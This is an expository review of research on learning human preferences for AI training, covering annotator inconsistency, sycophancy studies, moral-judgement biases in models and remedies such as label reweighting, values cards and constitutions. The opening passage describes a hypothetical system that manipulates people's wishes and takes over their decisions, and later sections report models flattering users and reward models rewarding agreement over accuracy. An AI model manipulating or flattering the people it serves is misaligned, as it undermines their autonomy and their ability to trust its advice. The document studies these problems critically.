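A capable system could also change the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that might show people manipulative adverts and then take their purchases as proof that they love the product. They also describe a case in which a system has a reason to change someone deliberately. Suppose honest help is worth 5 to a person, but the system could instead change her so that she seeks something easy to provide. It assigns a 2% chance to her new wishes being what she really values, which would make the result worth 10, and a 98% chance to their not being so, which would make it worth 4.95. The average is about 5.05, so the system changes her. If she isn't fully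 rational to begin with, it has a further reason to take over her decisions, because it could pursue her goals better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework contains no notion of self-determination. A system that gave proper weight to people's wish to run their own lives would behave differently, but it would have to learn about that wish from the same choices as everything else.

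The plan to correct the values later also depends on people noticing the problem. They would notice many biases, since a system that shared their poor sense of gravity would soon cause a crash. Flattery is harder to notice because the people best placed to complain enjoy it. If users rate the system highly and developers treat the ratings as a sign of success, nobody has much reason to use the time for correction that the system was supposed to provide. The objection is therefore most convincing for systems that optimise weakly, do limited jobs and are overseen by someone who can check the results by other means, and least convincing for a powerful system whose main check is the approval of the people it has learned to please.

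## Evidence from annotation data and trained models

The flattery calculation assumed that annotators share a bias and that a learner copies it. Checking this in practice requires answering three separate questions: whether annotators' labels contain systematic shifts, whether trained models show similar shifts, and whether the labels caused them. Most studies address only one of these. Even if a chatbot flatters people and its annotators liked flattery, their labels may not be the cause, because the model was also trained on a great deal of flattery from the internet before anyone compared its replies.

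### How consistently annotators score

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations don't express preferences, and they tested this on two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The team used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

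The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. All 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team judged that four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, the ratings in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations differed in the direction the team considered correct. For the other three pairs, which make the same request in different words, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of observations.

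The PRISM figure is also uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, so in the other 71 the annotator may have noticed a real difference. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included, since a much wider pool of PRISM pairs gave a rate of about 55%.

Inconsistency of this kind supports the second premise only if it pushes the average in one direction. In two of the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms, the average ratings barely differed (6.2 and 6.2 in one pair, 48.2 and 49.3 in the other), although some individuals gave the two versions very different scores. The third pair consists of requests for ways to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. The first version mentions ignoring alarms and the second suppressing automatic shutdown, and their average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. One annotator gave the first 100 and the second 0. Adding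 more annotators would not remove this gap of about 15 points. Framing may not explain the whole gap, however, because the first version is about increasing reactivity rapidly, which sounds more like sabotage than maximising power, the aim in the second.

The team also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
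|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One person gave a polite greeting 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

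These classifications depend on the researchers' judgement. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM participants scored the opening replies of up to four models side by side, so a greeting might have scored 100 next to poor alternatives and 50 next to better ones. The researchers also selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the 57% cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

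Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. For this result they used a different measure of inconsistency, comparing the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread in random sets of the same person's ratings. They then simulated votes by five annotators at a time. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 17 prompts are about 11% of the 150 in PluriHarms, and only the two counts together, 28 prompts, come close to 18.6%.

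Even 11% would matter to a developer, but it does not show that the consistent half judges better. Consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and the measure may favour strictness. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm near 100 will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions. Filtering could remove careful annotators along with careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering improves reward models.

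### Agreement and flattery in the labels

The evidence of a shared bias is better for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. A language model described how the two replies in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, style or agreement with the user's views. When the team used these features to predict which reply people had picked, agreement with the user was among the best predictors.

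The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a pick by more than about six percentage points. If agreement turns an even split into 56–44, the standard choice model with β = 1 implies a bias of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, compared with the 0.7 assumed in the flattery example. A bias of 0.24 would reduce the frank reply's lead from 0.4 to 0.16 without reversing the order. Training would then add flattery only where it lowers a reply's value by less than 0.24, so small biases are most likely to distort a model where pleasing the user does little harm to any one reply.

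Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Claude 2 (2023). When a user stated a common misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The persuasive replies gave reasons and the bare corrections did not, so the higher scores may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. All five assistants they tested, including GPT-4, were sycophantic. For instance, they judged a piece of writing more favourably if the user claimed to like it. But optimising against the reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and the language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The preference labels therefore seem to be only one cause of sycophancy.

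A 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, offers more direct evidence about causes. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, and within days users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

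Users' approval helped create the problem and then hide it. The behaviour became much worse with the update, which supports OpenAI's explanation. But the update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated them. Users rating replies to their own messages may also like flattery more than annotators do, since annotators usually read praise meant for somebody else.

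### Whether people want more flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. The wording suggests a relative increase (for example, from 40% to about 60%) rather than an increase of 49 percentage points. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned the human baselines, such as highly rated online comments. Commenters who win approval for judging a stranger's quarrel may be harsher than a friend would be, in which case comparing the models with friends would show a smaller gap.

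The team also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, some participants imagined themselves in a written conflict and read a reply from either a sycophantic AI or one told to be critical but polite. Others discussed their own conflicts with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. After one interaction with the sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The Decoder reports that this willingness fell by up to 28%, and that telling participants the reply came from an AI made no difference. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

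This looks like a mismatch, since most people presumably value their relationships and would not want a chatbot to make them more stubborn. But a drop in willingness to apologise is not always a mistake, because some participants may have been in the right. Comparing a flattering reply with a critical one also doesn't show which of them changed what people would have done on their own.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a March 2026 experiment in which 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30. One task was to decide how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. One group then decided at once, without talking to an AI, while the others chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o before deciding. The model had either baseline instructions, which imitated an ordinary chatbot, or more sycophantic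 ones, which told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to it made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot also supplied useful information, which outweighed its flattery. The more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, but it did not push people further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the conversations to polarise choices.

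Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were slightly less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although this last difference was statistically weak. The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether people want sycophancy, but their designs differ in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conflicts with other people | 30 tasks from economics and related fields, most with money at stake |
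| Comparison | A sycophantic AI and a non-sycophantic one | No AI, a typical AI and a more sycophantic one |
| Main outcome | What people said they were willing to do | What people chose |
| Preference | For the sycophantic AI | Not for the more sycophantic AI |

Both results could be right if people like some flattery but already get about as much as they want, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. They also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their baseline, with no clear upward trend over time. If annotators also want only so much flattery, a reward model trained on fresh comparisons would stop rewarding more of it beyond that point. The loss in the flattery example would then stop growing after the first step or two.

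That is reassuring about runaway flattery, but people may still enjoy more flattery than is good for them. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister also has more reason to want reassurance than someone dividing three dollars. The effects may also take time to appear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report such a delayed effect in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), and an annotator comparing two replies could hardly foresee it.

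### Models that prefer to do nothing, or to answer "no"

Moral dilemmas can be used to test whether models share human biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first study, in which a representative sample of 285 Americans and the models answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

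The second study found that most of the models, though not GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the wording could reverse their advice. People showed no such tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that with more realistic dilemmas, both biases remained strong in the models and people showed neither.

People disagree about whether a preference for inaction is an error, but a preference for the word "no" is hard to defend. The models are unlikely to have copied this preference from people's moral judgements, since people didn't show it.

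A model that answers "no" to a moral dilemma might be biased toward rejecting the proposal, toward the word "no", or toward whichever option comes last. To separate these biases, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reversed the question, swapped the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang collected about 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten models.

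On Huang's scale, −1 means always answering "no" and +1 always answering "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored −0.91 with reasoning off. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the answer's position for −0.21, while the model showed almost no preference for rejecting proposals as such. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, scored close to zero on the ordinary test with reasoning off. With neutral labels, however, it showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. An auditor who only reversed the question would have called Claude Sonnet 4.5 badly biased and GPT-5.6-Luna nearly unbiased. Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, showed only small effects of every kind at its highest reasoning setting.

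Many of these models also gave fairly stable moral judgements when Huang avoided yes-or-no questions. Their free-text decisions correlated strongly with separate numerical ratings of the two options, typically at 0.87. For a model like Sonnet 4.5, the bias therefore seems to come mostly from the answer format.

This matters for interpreting a newer test of omission bias, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same possible outcomes but different defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering badly. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks; in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver intervenes. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission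 bias.

The eight models in the main test ranged from Llama 3.1 (2024) to Qwen3.5 (2026). The bias appeared in 6% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Larger models showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash also recommended intervening in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas, so its lower rate of bias did not simply reflect greater consistency.

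These rates were higher because the team kept dilemmas on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random selection from the full pool. In both versions, "no" meant doing nothing, so a model biased towards the word would appear to have omission bias. Even a model without this bias might answer "no" both times, on the principle that a driver should neither order a death nor interfere with a friend's decision.

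### What fine-tuning passes on

None of these results shows where the models' biases came from. To investigate this, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without fine-tuning for use as a chatbot. In a passage quoted by Ethical Psychology (2025), they report "some evidence" that the fine-tuning induces both biases. The comparison can't show that human preferences are the cause, because Meta's fine-tuning combined human comparisons with written examples and a large amount of text that other models had generated.

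Other experiments suggest a larger role for pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky swapped fine-tuning data between models and tested them for more than 30 cognitive biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The data consisted of instructions with example answers, so the experiment does not show what effect pairwise human judgements would have had.

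Reward models learn from those judgements more directly, and their scores also depend on framing. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Brian Christian, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had ten open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then asked about the worst thing. The scores changed in ways that resembled human framing effects. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so this sensitivity could have come from the preference data or from the pretrained model. In a 2026 paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and other colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values even when trained on identical preference data.

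A comparison with human behaviour further complicates the idea of inheritance. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, and measured how well language models predicted what each participant did. Post-training, meaning the various kinds of training after pretraining, made the predictions worse in almost every direct comparison.

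The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 (2024) to 0.16 in Qwen3.5 (2026). Greater certainty in the models' answers does not fully explain the gap, because the models' accuracy in predicting people's choices also fell. Binz and colleagues suggest that models pick up human heuristics and biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them, but they did not test this explanation directly.

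RLHF can make a model more biased than its annotators, rather than more like them, because annotators reward what they like to read, which may differ from what they would do themselves. An annotator who picks flattering replies may be merely tactful herself and want her friends to be blunt. A model trained on her picks can become more flattering than she is because it learns what she responds to. Similarly, annotators who would intervene in a medical emergency might still prefer a chatbot that advises caution, because cautious advice is easier to defend. A model trained on their picks could then show more omission bias than they do.

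This would fit both the findings of Cheung and colleagues and those of Binz and colleagues, although neither group tested it. It also means that comparing people's choices with a model's can miss the effect of the labels. A better experiment would be to train copies of one model on labels that differ only in a known bias and measure how much each copy's behaviour changed.

### Learning from quick and careful choices

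Outside research on language models, economists have come closer to such an experiment. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan build on research suggesting that people show more prejudice when they choose quickly and without much thought. They argue that an algorithm trained on such choices will overestimate how prejudiced people want to be. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased.

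They then audited two of Facebook's algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from people's behaviour as they scroll, which is fairly automatic. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people usually think a little before adding one. They found that News Feed favoured posts by members of the user's own group. For example, White Americans were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslims in India were less likely to see posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

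The audits alone could not establish the cause, because the two algorithms differ in much more than how carefully people use them. The laboratory experiment makes the explanation more plausible because the researchers controlled the conditions under which people chose. Together, the audits and the experiment are some of the best evidence that a learner can pick up a bias that the people who supplied the data might reject on reflection.

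The lesson for annotation is less certain. Annotators of chatbot replies usually take longer over each choice than people scrolling through a feed. Slower judgement might make them like flattery less, as it seems to reduce prejudice. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to reflect, wording and order affected them no less.

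## Ways to reduce the mismatch and what each assumes

Because slower judgement may not remove these biases, some researchers give less weight to labels that look biased, or change how people produce labels. Others ask people about their ideals or values and use the answers to guide the system. Each remedy needs a standard for telling a bias from a value, and tends to work only where that standard gives a clear answer.

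### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the standard choice model but let β differ from label to label:

1. A language model looks at a question, the two answers and the person's pick, and estimates the probability D that the pick reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula turns D into a weight, β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))). The weight is 0.5 when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls as D rises.
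3. The reward model trains on all the labels, each with its own β, and a language model then trains against the reward model.

On the larger of their two datasets, they set k to 30 and θ to 0.4, so a label with D = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. Near the threshold, the formula therefore works much like a filter that deletes suspect labels.

Suppose three annotators pick the flattering reply and one picks the frank reply. While the two scores are nearly equal, the model gives every pick a probability of about 0.5, so a label with weight β pulls the scores towards the reply it favours with a force of β/2. If each flattering label has weight β₁ and the frank label has weight β₂, the total forces are 3β₁/2 and β₂/2. The frank reply scores higher only if β₁ is less than a third of β₂. If β₂ is 1, for example, a β₁ of 0.2 is low enough but 0.4 is not.

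Lowering every weight equally doesn't help. With a single β and three flattering picks to one frank pick, the best fit puts the flattering reply ahead by ln(3)/β, which is 1.1 when β = 1 and 11 when β = 0.1. The method also can't help if all four annotators pick the flattering reply, because every positive weight then favours that reply. The developer would have to reverse some of their picks.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The CogBias dataset covers 29 biases, after they left out stereotyping, and BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight, including the gambler's fallacy and sunk costs. No people supplied the labels. The team took a correct or least biased answer and a biased answer to each question, and marked the biased one as preferred three times for every time it marked the other. They then measured how often a small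 open model, Mistral 7B, gave the correct answer to new questions:

| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with one fixed β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Trained with a β for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The middle row is evidence that optimisation can enlarge an error. A quarter of the labels favoured the right answer, but the trained model hardly ever gave it on CogBias. The bottom row is a large improvement, though the BRU test had only 21 questions, too few to show that the method beat the untrained model. When the team used five biased labels for each correct one, the CogBias score fell to 53.5%, not much better than choosing between the two answers at random.

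The language model needs to assess the pick, not just the question. A variant that based the weights only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias did no better than a fixed β. That variant gives the biased and unbiased picks on a question the same weight, so the three-to-one majority remains.

The method also depends on whether the language model can recognise the bias. Compared with training with a fixed β, scores rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point or less for the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy. For some biases, the model's judgements could be consistently wrong. To correct for this, the team used 20 examples of each bias with known answers and reversed the judgements where necessary.

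This approach judges bias by accuracy, but nobody has an answer key for how much a kind tone should count. Without one, a developer might also correct too much. In the earlier flattery example, the frank reply is better by 0.4 by the annotators' own standards but gets only 43% of the picks. If the developer weights frank picks at 0.95 and flattering picks at 0.05, the best fit puts the frank reply ahead by about 3.4. The order is right, but the reward model now gives candour far more weight than the annotators do, and a system trained on it could be needlessly harsh. Tests with right answers can't reveal this problem, because scoring a right answer too highly does no harm.

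### Changing the question or training the judge

A developer can leave the preference model unchanged and try to make people's choices fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tested this with a simple computer game. A delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing one point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these scores and then compared pairs of short routes.

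People comparing routes could add up the points each one collects, as the usual choice model for RLHF assumes, or they could ask how far each one falls short of the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. These methods can rank routes differently. A route that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination may collect more points, but have higher regret, than one that heads straight there without arriving before the clip ends. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket may be a mistake even if the ticket wins.

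The team tried three interventions. They displayed each route's total or regret next to it, taught people to calculate one of these, or changed the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to use totals, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to use regret. The team then checked whether people's choices fitted the intended model better than those of a control group, and whether a learner could recover the game's goals better from them:

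| Intervention | People in each group | Did choices move towards the intended model? | Did the learner do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39–43 | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret, but worse for totals |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Only for totals | Yes, for both |
| Change the question | 9 | Clearly only for totals | Yes, for both |

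Displaying the numbers worked best, but a developer who already knew them would not need to ask people for their preferences. The other interventions are practical, and using the new question takes almost no extra effort. However, the groups were very small, and the team judged the learner's improvement by comparing curves, without a statistical test.

Rewording can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how much each route improved their prospects. The question significantly moved people's choices towards the regret model rather than the one the team had intended.

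The second row of the table shows that choices can fit a model better without making the goal easier to recover. People who learned to add up points did so, and their choices fitted the model better, but the learner recovered the game's goals less well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of totals, which can leave several different goals equally consistent with the choices. They nevertheless conclude that all the training helped.

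The gap could be much wider outside a game. A developer who trained annotators always to pick the longer reply could predict their choices perfectly from length without learning anything about what they value. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assigned participants a goal instead of relying on their own values, so they could check whether the learner had found it. That check isn't available for annotators weighing candour against kindness, because nobody has assigned them a correct balance between the two.

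Changing the question can also change which value people express. If the developer asked the annotator which reply would do more to improve the story, she would probably pick the frank one. Tone would influence her less, but so would her concern for a fragile user, because that concern isn't relevant to the new question. Changing the question is a good remedy if the developer has independent reasons to think that improving the story is what matters. Otherwise, it replaces the annotator's judgement about what matters with the developer's.

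Telling people what their answers are for can also change what they answer. In 2024, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool reported an experiment in which people received offers to split a sum of money and could reject an offer at a cost to themselves. They rejected unfair offers more often when they believed their decisions would train an AI system. They seem to have wanted the system to act more fairly than they otherwise would themselves. A developer who wants to learn people's ideals might welcome this, but one who wants to predict their behaviour would have to treat it as a distortion.

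### Asking what people want to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wishes they didn't want cigarettes. A developer can use this by asking people both what they are inclined to choose and what they would ideally choose, then training the model on the ideal choices.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Poruz Khambatta, Shwetha Mariadassou, Joshua Morris and Christian Wheeler built two recommendation systems and compared them in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. One system predicted what each person would actually choose, and the other predicted what that person would ideally choose. Recommendations based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off and more often thought they had spent their time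 well. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again.

Here, a choice counts as biased if it departs from the person's own ideals. If someone clicks on gossip but wishes she read more science, the system treats the click as a lapse. Nobody else has to decide that science is better, and someone whose ideal is to relax with gossip can still have that. The experiment also shows that a system trained only on clicks can miss something people say they care about.

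But the evidence that people were better off is what they said in a short experiment. Someone who has just read an educational article may feel virtuous and report that it was time well spent, whether or not it did her any good. People may also overstate their ideals, as Hanson argues they do with distant matters, or give the answer that sounds best. A stronger test would follow participants for months to see whether they kept using the service or came to resent it.

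*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm with posts in chronological order. The algorithm showed people more angry posts and more hostility to their political opponents, and people did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. Many people's ideal is to be open-minded, but when asked about a particular post, they may still prefer the one they agree with. Asking people to judge posts is therefore different from asking about their ideals, even if both are better than counting clicks.

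Annotation adds a further difficulty, because Khambatta and colleagues asked people about recommendations for themselves, whereas an annotator judges a reply to somebody else. She might say that she would like to be someone who welcomes frank criticism, but her answer doesn't reveal whether the user with the short story shares that ideal.

### Interviewing people about their values

If choices mix values with habit and distraction, a developer could start from the values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They worry mainly that people asked for their values usually offer a single word or a political slogan, which gives a system little guidance. They therefore define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else.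 Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

Their procedure works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the reply should take into account. If she answers with a slogan, it asks what good the slogan protects, or about a time when she acted on it.
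3. The chatbot writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits it until she is satisfied.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context. Participants say whether that person has become wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The result is a "moral graph", which a ranking method then uses to find the strongest values for each context.

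The ranking method is PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Support accumulates along the arrows, so if people think value A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, both judgements count in D's favour, even if few people compared D with B directly.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else. This suits the annotator's problem because she may not have to rank candour against kindness. She might recognise a third value, such as telling people about flaws in a way that helps them keep working, that captures what she cared about in both.

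In a trial on divisive questions with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 97% of participants arrived at a values card. The graph linked 85 values with 100 arrows, which formed a loop in only one small group of values. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise.

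It is less clear what the agreement shows, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move from one value to the other look like an improvement. People may have been responding to the story's persuasiveness. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own bias could affect the results. A developer could test this with an equally persuasive story about someone moving in the opposite direction. If many people approved of both moves, the arrow would reflect the framing rather than their values.

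Participants who were shown a mixture of values picked those from the question they had chosen 38.2% of the time and those from other questions 38.3% of the time. The team concludes that the values generalise to new situations. But the result could also mean that the cards describe things so agreeable that people accept them anywhere, which would undermine the claim that the cards give precise guidance.

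### Written principles

A written constitution is a simpler way to begin with values. In the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, a language model judges which of two replies follows them better, and these judgements replace some of the human comparisons. The public can also supply the principles. A list of principles is short enough for outsiders to read and dispute, unlike a large set of human comparisons.

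Klingefjord and colleagues object that such principles are often too vague to settle anything. When Anthropic and its partners asked members of the public for principles, people agreed on statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must "be helpful to users" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could give the answers so the student passes, refuse so the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The principle alone does not determine which is most helpful, so the system has to interpret it again in every new case. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong can have unforeseen effects on other cases.

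The criticism is fair, but three of the people who make it in *Full-Stack Alignment* also designed the moral graph. A constitution can be more detailed than they suggest. Anthropic's January 2026 version, for example, is long and gives reasons for many of its principles, which should help a model apply them to new cases. Explanations leave less room for interpretation than slogans do, though they can't remove it.

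### Where bias can return

Values cards and constitutions share a problem: a person or a model still has to apply them to cases. To train a model on a moral graph, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the strongest value for the context and having annotators or a language model rate how well each reply fits it. They had not yet trained a model this way when they published. Annotators would no longer say which reply they prefer, but they would still have to read both and form an impression.

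In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two recorded interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke with a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing than those who saw the cold version did, and most did not realise that his manner had influenced their ratings. A reply's warmth can probably inflate an annotator's rating of its honesty in the same way.

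The problem is smaller when the criterion is specific. Anyone can check whether a reply mentions that the opening is slow, but tone can influence whether annotators judge the reply honest. A developer could therefore break a value down into checkable questions, but someone has to choose them and decide how much each one counts. If the questions cover flaws but not encouragement, the results will favour blunt replies even if annotators answer every question accurately.

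Using a language model to apply the principles doesn't avoid the problem either. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing replies to sound more flattering, AI judges often switched to preferring them. The principles themselves aren't always sound, since the order in which philosophers saw the cases influenced which principles they endorsed. Principles are still useful because a developer can check whether a particular rating fits them, which makes a bias easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

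### Treating preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep collecting preferences but treat them as evidence of the values behind them, which the system should try to follow. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally makes a choice.

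For example, the annotator might rate the frank reply higher on candour and the flattering one higher on kindness, without having decided how to weigh the two. A standard reward model would still give each reply a single score. A three-stage model could record both the conflict and her indecision. A system could use that record to look for a reply that does well on both, or to ask the user what kind of feedback they want.

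The learner has to infer the earlier stages from the final choice, which is difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not contain enough information to do this. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for words such as "helpful" and "honest", and that a more structured model of human thinking could then use those meanings.

Another proposal is for the learner to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, rather than rely on a list of known biases that might leave one out. The learner could then explain many errors as shortcuts and give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. This might separate hurried choices from considered ones.

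The assumption can mislead a learner that uses response times, even though it seems reasonable. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants took longer over their less typical answers, so weighting slow answers most heavily would give extra weight to the less typical ones.

For systems with many uses, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further. They propose that these systems follow standards for their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Editors and writing teachers already have such standards. Most would agree that someone who asks whether a story is ready to submit should be told its main flaws tactfully. This gives the developer a reason to prefer the frank reply, regardless of which reply anyone clicks.

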